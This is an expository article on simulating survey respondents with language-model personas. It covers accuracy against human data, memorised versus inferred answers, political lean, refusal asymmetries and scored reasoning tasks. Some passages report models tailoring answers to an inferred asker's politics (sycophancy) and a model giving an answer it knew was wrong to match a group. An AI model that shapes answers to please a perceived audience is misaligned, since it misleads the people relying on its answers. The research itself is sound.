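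On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was correct 59.3% of the time. Simulations based on demographics were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for those based on interviews alone and 72.8% for those based on interviews and survey answers. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, because a simulation can't be expected to predict those answers better than people repeat them. The combined simulation then scores 92% and the demographic simulation 76%, but always giving the most common answer scores 75% without distinguishing between people. A more informative measure is how much of the gap in raw accuracy between the most common answer and people's own consistency (79.5%) a simulation closes.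 The combined simulation closes 67% of this gap, a substantial improvement, while the demographic simulation closes only 5% and is barely better than guessing the most common answer.

The interviews and surveys also helped at the other levels. The spread of answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. With demographic facts alone, the simulation agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person it was imitating (61%). With the combined material, it agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Accuracy also varied less by education and income than it had with demographic facts alone, and no more than people's own consistency varied, which answers one of Peng and colleagues' complaints.

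The results on ideology resemble the exaggerating simulation in the invented table. Across 92 questions related to ideology, the average answer had no important lean to the left or right. But people's attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.38 in the combined version. Checking only for overall political lean would have missed that the simulations overstated how far liberals and conservatives differ.

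These results are much better than those of the digital twins, and the difference in models is probably not the only reason. Many of the twins' 500 answers concerned personality and cognitive tests, while the new studies asked about subjects such as luxury goods and online privacy. By contrast, the interviews and the General Social Survey both cover social attitudes, so the model could predict attitudes from related attitudes. In the economic games, where a person's stated opinions are less useful for prediction, the richer material neither improved accuracy nor reduced hyper-rationality.

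Simulations may be more useful for predicting the results of experiments. Across the five experiments that participants completed, the simulated and human treatment effects correlated at 0.92, but with so few experiments, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The simulations were much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Even the combined version overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who trusted an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about 40 people for a study that needed 1,000.

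Some commercial systems have also done well. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, describes research led by the London School of Economics and New York University in which one synthetic platform's results closely matched those from seven online sampling services and 7,755 participants in the United Kingdom. Using several panels is a good idea because human samples don't agree perfectly either, and a simulation shouldn't have to match them more closely than they match each other. Forecasts of new events are a harder test. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

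### Why agreement with people cannot settle a claim about reasoning

When a synthetic sample doesn't match human survey results at some level, it can't support conclusions about people at that level. If Republican and Democratic personas differ by 44 points and real partisans differ by 16, researchers can't use the simulation to measure how partisan the public is, even if its overall result is accurate.

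If a model's answers match those from a human survey, they can support conclusions about how people answer, at least on similar questions, but not about how the model produced its answers. In the interview study, the transcripts directly contained the answer to about one in ten scored survey questions, even after the researchers had removed overlapping questions. For about four in ten more, the transcripts contained information from which the model could infer the answer. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish between finding an answer in a transcript and inferring it. Argyle and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's human-like output comes from human-like associations between concepts, but all four of their criteria examine only the output.

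Suppose that 44% of Republican personas call the gun study strong, the same share as among real Republicans. One model could reach that figure by having gun owners say "weak" and everyone else say "strong", without using anything in the study. Another could assess the study's methods but apply a stricter standard because the result favours gun control. If the study were badly designed, only the second model's figure should fall. The survey comparison can't distinguish the two models because both match the survey result.

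The human figure also does not show whether anyone reasoned well. A model can match or miss it with or without distorted reasoning. If real Republicans judge the study through motivated reasoning, a model could match their ratings by predicting them accurately, while its own reasoning stayed undistorted. A model whose reasoning did become distorted in the role could miss the human figure because it also caricatured Republicans.

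When a survey question has a right answer, simulating people accurately is different from answering correctly. If 40% of people get a question about the gun study's data wrong, a faithful synthetic sample should also get it wrong 40% of the time. A simulated respondent that always answers correctly reads the data well but is a poor simulation of those people. A persona that makes the expected share of mistakes matches the human error rate but misreads the data, and the researcher still has to find out whether its mistakes favour the persona's side.

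## Answers recalled from published surveys and experiments

A model can reproduce human answers, or a gap between parties, because its training text already contained them. For the gun study, this could happen in three ways. A pollster may have published how many Republicans and Democrats trust research on guns, and the model could answer in roughly those proportions. Without any figures, it could draw on articles and posts that describe Republicans as sceptical of such research. Or the researcher may have borrowed the design from a famous experiment on partisan bias, and the model could reproduce that experiment's result. In each case, the Republican persona would rate the study lower even though the model had not evaluated the study's methods, and the gap would look like biased reasoning.

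### Published survey percentages

To test whether models recall published figures, Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked three models for the results of six named survey questions, 180 times in all, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The models declined every time. Doudkin then removed that option and pressed for a best recollection. Two models complied, and their average errors were 7.1 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 when they had estimated the figures. So a model that declines to give a result may still have some memory of it. But the improvement is much too small to suggest that the models had memorised a table of results, and some answers got worse. In one survey, 3.9% of Americans had been victims of a crime, and pressing for a recollection moved the estimate from 8.4% to 10.1%.

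A stronger test uses unpublished results. Doudkin, who discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, used a survey's raw data to calculate the answers of three narrow groups, such as Southern men aged 18 to 29 with no more than a high-school education. Using the national figures as estimates for these groups would give an average error of 7.0 points. Asking the models directly about each group gave an average error of 7.5 points, and using personas with the group's traits gave 7.7, even with the better of two answer formats. Direct questions about published national figures had an average error of 6.3 points.

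Recall of national tables would produce this pattern, but Doudkin deliberately chose groups that differed sharply from the country as a whole, which makes them hard to predict by any method. A follow-up with 30 more groups was more favourable to the models. They were fairly good at predicting which groups would be above or below average on an item (median correlations of 0.79 and 0.86, probably inflated by the choice of groups), but their estimates of the level were off by about 4.5 points. They seem to have learned something about how groups differ, which a national table doesn't show.

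### Opinions that text attributes to a group

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has compared models' answers to familiar and new questions. In its first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave models the profiles of 1,500 respondents, including party and ideology. On approval of Donald Trump, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by about 4 points on average across the answer options. Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules, which came up after the model's training data ended. Among the simulated respondents, 59% were in favour and none chose "don't know", compared with 28% and 29% of real people.

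It is tempting to conclude that the model remembered the first answer and had to guess the second. But the approval figure was new as well. Verasight polled people in June 2025, months after the cutoff that Morris gives, so the model cannot have read the result. It could have read that Republicans like Trump and Democrats don't, and the profiles stated each person's party. Zoning divides the parties much less clearly, so the same profiles were less useful. (The missing "don't knows" explain only part of the error. Among people who gave an opinion, 39% were in favour.)

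A later comparison supports this reading. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, asked 2,000 adults 52 single-answer questions and asked GPT-5.2 the same questions using those adults' profiles. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. One of the most accurate results, with an error of 3.8 points, was for a question about interest in visiting an imaginary theme park called "Trump Land". Probably no one had polled on this before, but the profiles included each person's 2024 vote, which is a strong predictor of the answer. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees, which party does little to predict.

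Synthetic survey answers can be inaccurate even on familiar, partisan topics. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) added people's voting records and views on tariffs to the profiles. Its best set-up was within a point of the human figure for congressional voting intentions, but GPT-5 with the fullest profiles missed by 11.3 points on immigration.

In a study of bias, recall of the parties' usual positions is the hardest kind to exclude. A question written after the training cutoff has no published answer in the training text, but the text still contains those positions. A model could therefore rate a gun study published last week based on the persona's party and the study's conclusion.

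### Forecasts of the 2026 midterm elections

Elections offer a cleaner version of the cutoff test because the result does not yet exist when the model answers. Five weeks before the election, Verasight forecast 14 Senate races by having GPT-6-sol estimate the votes of 1,000 personas per state. The forecasts were less accurate than polling averages, with a root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) of 8.3 points against 6.4. The synthetic margins were on average 5.7 points too Republican, compared with 3.8 for the polls. The synthetic forecasts had the correct winner in nine races, and the polls in ten. With only 14 races, these comparisons are imprecise.

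In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) estimated the Democratic lead in the House elections using more elaborate personas, which had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The estimate was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the added detail moved the estimate from below the polling average to well above it. Jonaitis and colleagues do not regard predictive accuracy as established. They also compared the estimate with polls rather than the election result, and if House polls leaned Republican as the Senate polls did, the true error was smaller than ten points.

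A model making these forecasts cannot have memorized the outcome, but it may remember how each state and group voted last time, which is useful for any forecast. Verasight also adjusted its mix of personas to fit the 2024 result. A mediocre forecast does not show that a model's earlier successes came from memory, because future elections are harder for pollsters too. A fair test would run the same method on past and future races and compare the results with polls in both.

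### Famous experiments

Researchers saw early on that models may know classic experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) therefore altered details in three of the four well-known studies it simulated. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the idea more systematically by separately varying the prompt, which either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the materials, which were either the textbook ones or invented ones with the same structure.

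One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with the textbook lines and 39% with invented strings of symbols. In some replies it stated the correct length but then gave the group's answer. A researcher who had mentioned Asch in the prompt could have reported that the model was highly prone to social pressure.

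Two Llama models hardly conformed until Bose both named the experiment and added a persona who "values group harmony highly". Llama 3.3 70B then conformed in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols. This gap would be expected if the model had learned how people behave in the line experiment specifically. However, Llama also did worse on the symbol task when answering alone, so the two versions are not perfectly matched.

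Changing the materials does not always weaken an effect. People tend to avoid risks when a choice is framed as a gain and accept them when it is framed as a loss. gpt-oss-120B showed this pattern only when the prompt named the experiment, and the difference was larger for an invented story (79 percentage points) than for the textbook one about a disease (62 points). The model cannot have been repeating a memorised percentage for the invented story, but it could have known what such experiments are supposed to show and applied that to new content. Bose suggests giving the wrong name, for example calling the conformity task a study of something else, to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but has not yet run this test. Each version used a single story, and all the results except those on conformity come from one model.

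New materials can also change which answer is sensible. When Bose suggested a number before asking for an estimate, the suggestion did not affect gpt-oss-120B's estimate if the model could recall the true quantity, but the model almost copied the suggestion if the quantity was invented. People's estimates fall between these extremes. Copying the suggestion is hardly a bias when the quantity is invented, because the suggestion is the only information available.

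### Asking the model to identify the study

A researcher can show the model the materials and ask where they come from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogGym*, a large comparison of models with people on published psychology experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title of the paper in 29 of 175 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. For both models, the accuracy of the recalled title did not correlate significantly with how well the model's answers matched people's (r was about 0.1). Recognising a study therefore does not prove that the model used what it knew about it, and a model that cannot name the paper may still have learned the finding from textbooks.

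A multiple-choice quiz can test whether a model recalls a text without using its title. The model has to pick out the original wording from among altered copies. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), two models did so for 26.1% and 28.6% of published descriptions of places, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. They scored 26.0% and 30.6% on unpublished descriptions. A model may pick the original because it reads more naturally, so the quiz needs unpublished texts for comparison.

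### Replications of Many Labs 2

Language models do not always repeat famous findings. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology studies with large human samples. Of the eight studies they could analyse, three agreed with the human replication. They could not analyse the other six because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. One of the six was a well-known shopping problem by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people are more willing to travel for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one. GPT-3.5 had very probably read about this problem, but it failed to reproduce the result, choosing to travel every time in both conditions.

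Personas did not always bring models' answers closer to people's. Park and colleagues asked whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, this time giving each run a random demographic profile. The model said no in all 982 runs, whereas 17% of people in Many Labs 2 had said yes. Wong and Maier had more success in the pilot results of *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, using profiles that included personality traits. Results agreed with Many Labs 2 in 7.7% of studies without personas and 37.5% with them, and answers varied 2.4 times as much with personas. Those percentages probably represent only 1 study of 13 and 6 of 16.

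Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested whether simulated participants could predict which findings would replicate. Nine of their 14 studies had replicated in people and five had not. The small model Mistral 7B achieved an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of its predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications that it identified. Predicting that all 14 studies would replicate scores 78%. However, the models seldom produced an effect that had failed to replicate in people. They may have learned enough about human behaviour to reject false findings, but they may also have read which studies failed, since the outcomes of Many Labs 2 had been public for years. Only a test on unpublished replications could distinguish these explanations.

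### Where recall shades into inference

All these tests depend on a distinction between recall and inference, which is partly a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a poll about "Trump Land" predicts the answers from what it has learned about Trump voters. Most people would call that a reasonable inference, but the same associations would let a model rate the gun study without considering its methods. Excluding everything a model has learned would also exclude its ability to generalise.

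Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models generalise to text that looks similar rather than to text with a similar meaning. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from that research and altered their meaning by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter. The table gives average ratings for four of them, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

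| Original wording and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, changed to "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly "neighbor", changed to "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers, changed to notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information, changed to taking it | −2.30 to −1.16 | −3.94 to −2.59 |

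In the first two scenarios, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, barely responded to a change in the sentence that reversed people's judgement. In the other two, it responded slightly more than people did. So its answers were not stock judgements throughout, but they did not reliably reflect what the sentence said either. Schröder and colleagues also report discrepancies in Centaur, a model further trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments.

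A claim about biased reasoning depends less on where an answer came from than on whether it changes with the evidence in the prompt. Suppose a researcher keeps the persona, the topic and the conclusion of the gun study but replaces its sound comparison of similar states with a badly flawed one. If the Republican persona calls the study strong 30% of the time with the sound comparison and 29% with the flawed one, it is giving a stock opinion, whether that opinion came from a poll, a newspaper or an inference about Republicans. If the figure falls from 30% to 6%, the model has taken the study's methods into account, although a learned opinion may still be lowering both ratings. Researchers can apply the same test to published reasoning problems, such as a widely used one about a skin cream, by changing the numbers so that a memorised answer would be wrong.

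The researcher also needs a version that changes the wording but not the evidence. If the rating changes just as much under this harmless paraphrase, it is not tracking the evidence. Even if the rating passes this test, the model may be reacting to a cue. It could have learned to associate "randomised" with "strong" and rate any study higher that contains the word. A version that keeps the word but describes a trial in which most participants dropped out would help show whether the rating depends on more than the word.

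## Refusals, political lean and other defaults of the model

A rating that tracks the evidence can still be too high or too low because of the model's defaults. Even without a persona, the model leans politically, tends towards cautious answers and refuses some topics. A persona prompt doesn't remove these defaults, and they may affect a Republican persona differently from a Democratic one.

A no-persona baseline can show how much each persona prompt contributes to the gap between them. If the model calls the same gun study strong 60% of the time with a Democratic persona, 30% with a Republican persona and 58% with no persona, almost the whole gap comes from the Republican prompt.

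### The political lean of current models

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 41 models 46 policy questions and placed their answers on the same scale as those of 60,000 American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative gave more liberal answers than the average woman in the survey. On bills from Congress, however, the models looked moderate compared with real legislators.

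The lean also varied by issue. On health care, public spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. A general questionnaire could therefore overstate a model's lean on gun research, so the baseline should use the study's own questions.

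Instruction training seems to produce much of the models' political lean. In three model families tested by Aldahoul and colleagues, the versions trained only on text were mostly near the centre. The instruction-trained versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans were about 7 points apart. The researchers told the models to pretend to be US voters, which is a thin persona, but most answers stayed the same without that instruction.

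The format of the questions can considerably change a model's apparent political lean. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and asked nine leading ones to vote on 48 real referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main condition, so the comparison covers the other eight. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but tended to agree most with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. A model's position on the first did not predict its position on the second. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This is caution about change rather than a lean to the right, but it would look like conservatism in a study that used only left-wing proposals.

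Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight open models on the Political Compass Test, a 62-item quiz, with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results. Random answers in this design average out to the exact centre of the compass, so a model near the centre may be giving moderate answers or answers that depend little on the questions.

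The political lean appears in writing tasks as well as quizzes. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected 148,302 responses to Swedish writing tasks from six models before the 2026 election. All six models were closer to the Social Democrats than to any other party.

Part of the measured lean may depend on who the model assumes is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 partisan survey questions. When the prompt did not describe the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. The figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, the models guessed 75% of the time that an undescribed asker wanted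 the answer Democrats prefer. A no-persona baseline is still a useful reference point, but it isn't politically neutral.

### Motivated reasoning studies on models without personas

Pate and colleagues repeated four whole human experiments on language models without using personas. The human studies had 8,558 participants and 73 conditions in all. They covered the energy law described earlier, as well as fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and an immigration bill, and tax cuts and an education bill. Some conditions encouraged party loyalty, for example by stressing how divided the parties were. Others encouraged accuracy, for example by warning readers about politicised science. Each of the ten models received the original texts and questions, with at least 44 runs per condition and 3,574 runs in total.

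The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how people and models ranked the conditions by support for the policy, or by the change in support. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of conditions in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. Ten models and four studies should give 40 correlations, but the researchers could calculate only 22. They excluded a model from a study if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition.

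The 22 correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Only three were both positive and statistically significant, and none was strong by the researchers' standard. The highest, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, means the model put roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as people did.

Missing answers often depended on the condition. On the energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly failed to answer when the prompt had no motivational cue, while Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt encouraged party loyalty. Asking five of the models to explain their reasoning produced more answers and reduced missing correlations from 7 to 3 out of 20. Even then, the highest correlation was only 0.38, so non-response doesn't explain the poor match.

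This is good evidence about models without personas, but much weaker evidence about models with partisan ones. A warning that you will have to justify your party affiliation can have little effect if you have no party. Where the original studies split their results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because models usually lean Democratic, but a model with that lean still has no party to be loyal to.

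In the study of fracking and nanotubes, the researchers added profiles that included party, and every correlation stayed below 0.24. However, this analysis averaged over Republicans and Democrats, so partisan shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The researchers also did not compare the original results with a second human sample, so it is unclear how high the correlations could have been.

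### How refusals can create a gap between personas

Refusals can distort a persona study if the model refuses more often as one persona than as another, and these differences can be arbitrary. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) found that one Gemma model refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On attitude questions, GPT-4 refused 23% of the time as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 98% as the far-right politician Jörg Haider, although the reason it gave, that it couldn't answer as a real person, applied equally to both.

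*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models and found that the model and the task affected refusals more than the persona did. When rating offensive text, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Newer models didn't always refuse less, however, as Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. Answer format also affected refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 23% of these ratings overall but 55% when the prompt left the form of the answer open.

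Some newer models still refuse often, but the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how much refusals distort a comparison. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares answers to paired versions of questions about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused about equally often, in 21.1% and 22.2% of responses. But GPT-OSS refused one version of a pair and answered the other in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen, so Qwen's refusals would unbalance a comparison far more.

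An invented example shows how the treatment of refusals can change a result. A model is asked 100 questions with known right answers, 50 about skin cream and 50 about gun laws, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. If it answered every question, it would get 45 of the skin-cream questions and 30 of the gun questions right as either persona. As the Democrat it does answer every question, but as the Republican it refuses 25 of the gun questions, including 15 that it would have got right.

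| Treatment of refusals | Democrat correct | Republican correct | Democrat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Drop them | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| Assume every refused answer would have been right | 75% | 85% | −10 points |
| Keep only questions that both personas answered | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The personas have the same ability, but the first treatment makes the Republican persona look worse and the second makes it look better. Dropping the refusals makes it look better because this removes hard questions from the Republican's test but not from the Democrat's.

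Bounds avoid guessing what the model would have said. If a persona answers a share a of all questions correctly and refuses a share m, its accuracy without refusals would lie between a and a + m. The Democrat's lead must then lie between

a_D − a_R − m_R and a_D − a_R + m_D

which here is between −10 and 15 points. The range is as wide as the two refusal rates added together, so high refusal rates make it uninformative. In this case, the honest conclusion is that the data don't show which persona does better.

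Keeping only the questions that both personas answered gives the right result here only because the refusals were unrelated to whether the answer would have been correct. If the model refused precisely when the evidence went against the Republican persona's side, dropping those questions would hide the distortion the researcher was looking for. Researchers should therefore report refusal rates as a result in their own right, by persona and by the side the evidence favours. They should count refusals separately when the model cites the persona's identity as the reason, because these are closer to imitated incompetence than to caution.

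Bounds can also show that a finding is robust. In Barmettler's study, Mistral voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and 82% in Romansh, but it declined to answer 42% of the time in Romansh. Counting all those refusals as noes would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%, and counting them all as yeses would raise it to about 90%, both far above the German figure.

Refusals can also make a model look less biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B had the highest gender-bias score of the models tested when it answered ambiguous multiple-choice questions (16.4%) and the lowest when it answered in its own words (1.4%). The paper attributes the general drop in scores mainly to more refusals, so the low score is weak evidence that the model had become fairer.

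### When one side's persona is harder to play

A model's political lean can create an asymmetry between personas even if both party labels have equally strong effects. Suppose a researcher shows a model equally good studies for and against gun control. With no persona, the model calls the pro-control studies strong 10 percentage points more often than the anti-control studies. Each party label shifts this difference by 15 points towards its own side, so the Democrat persona favours pro-control studies by 25 points and the Republican persona favours anti-control studies by only 5. Without the no-persona baseline, the researcher would report that the Democrat persona is very partisan and the Republican persona is nearly fair.

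The Republican persona is harder to play in the sense that it would have to move the model by 35 points to be as partisan as the Democrat persona, which moves it by 15. A researcher could strengthen the Republican prompt, perhaps by listing the persona's convictions, but the two prompts would then differ in more than party.

If the researcher measures each persona's distance from the baseline, the model's lean can have the opposite effect and make the Republican persona look more partisan. This happens when the default answers are already so far left that a Democratic label can't move them much further. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar asymmetry when their prompts described the person asking the question. Claiming to be a conservative Republican moved the answers eight times as far as claiming to be a progressive Democrat. Models with a stronger left lean also shifted further to the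 right (r = 0.80), which the researchers take as support for the limited-room explanation. I would not put much weight on that correlation, because it comes from only six models and any chance error in a model's baseline affects both measures.

Studies of personas give mixed support to the idea that the default lean makes Republicans harder to play. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) told GPT-4o that it was both a Democrat and a Republican, in both orders, and on average the model favoured Democratic traits. This suggests that the default lean can determine the answer when the persona leaves it open. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that Republican personas matched real people less well than Democratic ones in most settings, even in models without instruction training. Such models were mostly near the centre in Aldahoul and colleagues' tests, so a lean from instruction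 training can't be the whole explanation.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had seven models, all now old, write statements for personas with a given stance. A model's own multiple-choice answer barely predicted which side of an issue it would argue more reliably (51.5%, where chance is 50%). Whether the stance was typical of the persona's group mattered more. On political topics, the statements supported the assigned stance 92.5% of the time when it was typical and 75.9% when it was not.

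It is unusual for a Republican to accept good evidence for gun control, or for a Democrat to accept good evidence against it. If the model falls back on the stereotype in both cases, its answers will look like motivated reasoning on both sides.

### Neutral and placebo personas

Adding a persona to a prompt tells the model to play someone and also specifies whom. A no-persona baseline cannot separate the effects of these two changes. It can help to add a placebo persona, a role instruction in the same form whose content should not affect the answer, such as "You are a person who was born in March".

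Luz de Araujo and Roth used 30 versions of "helpful assistant" as controls for 162 other personas. Answers varied less under the controls than under the other personas, and were mostly close to the no-persona baseline. There were exceptions, such as GPT-3.5, which rated tweets as more racist under the controls than with no persona. The spread among controls shows how large a difference has to be before it is meaningful. If a model calls the gun study strong between 52% and 62% of the time under the 30 controls, a rate of 30% under another persona would be notable, but 50% would be too close to the control range.

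"Helpful assistant" describes the character the model plays by default, so controls that use this phrase test sensitivity to wording but not the effect of playing a human. The control persona of a person born in March does test that effect, although the model may still fill in an age, a country and a set of opinions.

An "average human" persona may not be neutral, because its effect depends on how the model portrays such a person. On tweets without persuasion techniques, Antelmi and colleagues' "typical" user did not fall between the left-leaning and right-leaning ones. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as an "ordinary American", answers moved slightly to the right of those for an undescribed asker. The shift was 0.035 on their scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. They could not tell whether the model portrays the ordinary American as leaning slightly right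 or the undescribed asker as leaning slightly left.

An average opinion may be one that nobody holds. If half the public calls a study strong and the other half calls it weak, a model might answer "mixed" for the average person.

On questions with right answers, the persona "an average human" also implies average ability. Many people misread a table of results, so a model that plays the role well should sometimes misread it too. Its accuracy could fall below the no-persona baseline without any political bias, and a partisan persona that makes the same mistakes would look unbiased compared with the average-human persona.

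## How tasks with right answers can separate attitude from distorted reasoning

Changing the gun study's methods can show whether a persona's rating responds to the evidence, but not whether it responds by the right amount, because there is no correct rating to compare it with. A scored task is a question with a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, if a researcher shows the persona a table of results and asks which group did better, the right answer can be calculated from the table. The researcher can then count the persona's errors and check whether they tend to favour its side.

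### The skin-cream problem

The best-known task of this kind comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). Participants were told about a fictional trial of a new cream for skin rashes. A table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse among those who had used the cream for two weeks and those who had not. Participants saw only the counts, and the last column here adds the percentages they needed.

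| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223/298 ≈ 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107/128 ≈ 84% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. They were more likely to get worse, because 25% of their rashes worsened, compared with 16% among those who didn't use it.

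Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to read only the top row, where three times as many cream users improved as got worse. This ignores the untreated group, whose rashes improved even more often. The other is to compare only the figures in the first column, 223 and 107, without accounting for the cream group being more than twice as large. The problem is hard enough that the arithmetic in Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* had to be corrected after readers pointed out mistakes.

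In a second version, the researchers swapped the two column headings and kept the numbers the same. Now 25% of people who used the cream had improved, compared with 16% of those who didn't, so the cream worked. The swap reverses the right answer without making the arithmetic harder, which makes the design useful for studying bias.

### The same numbers about gun control

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen and the number where it had risen. With the headings in one order, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the data were evidence against the ban. With the headings swapped, the data supported it. Each of the 1,111 American participants saw one of the four versions and also took a test of numeracy, which is the ability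 and inclination to reason with numbers.

Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly. Among the most numerate 10%, about 75% solved the skin-cream problem, but only 57% solved the gun problem.

On the gun problem, people were more likely to make errors when the data contradicted their political side. The researchers used a regression to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans. Among people with high numeracy, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. On the skin-cream problem, the two parties did not differ meaningfully.

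Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people use their skill selectively. They accept a shortcut's answer if it is welcome and check the numbers if it isn't. The researchers regard this as rational in a sense, because one person's beliefs about guns won't change the law but may make that person lose friends. A language model has no friendships to protect, so the same pattern in a model given a persona would need a different explanation.

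The results are evidence against another explanation, that participants picked their party's answer without reading the table. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as highly numerate ones when the data supported their side. Instead, highly numerate Republicans beat less numerate ones by 21 points when the data went against the ban, and highly numerate Democrats beat less numerate ones by 32 points when the data supported it.

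Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to be right when the data went against the ban. Kahan and colleagues did not predict this and suggest that many people on both sides expected such a ban to fail. A researcher who tested only Republicans could easily have mistaken this shared expectation for partisan bias.

### How well the human results have held up

Later studies give stronger support to the finding that people read a political table more accurately when it favours their side than to the claim that numeracy widens this gap. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found the basic effect in two British experiments and list several earlier studies that also found it. They did not find that numeracy strengthened the effect in either experiment, and the earlier results they cite on that point conflict. Connor,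 Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. They also found the basic effect, but the most numerate people were no more polarised than the others.

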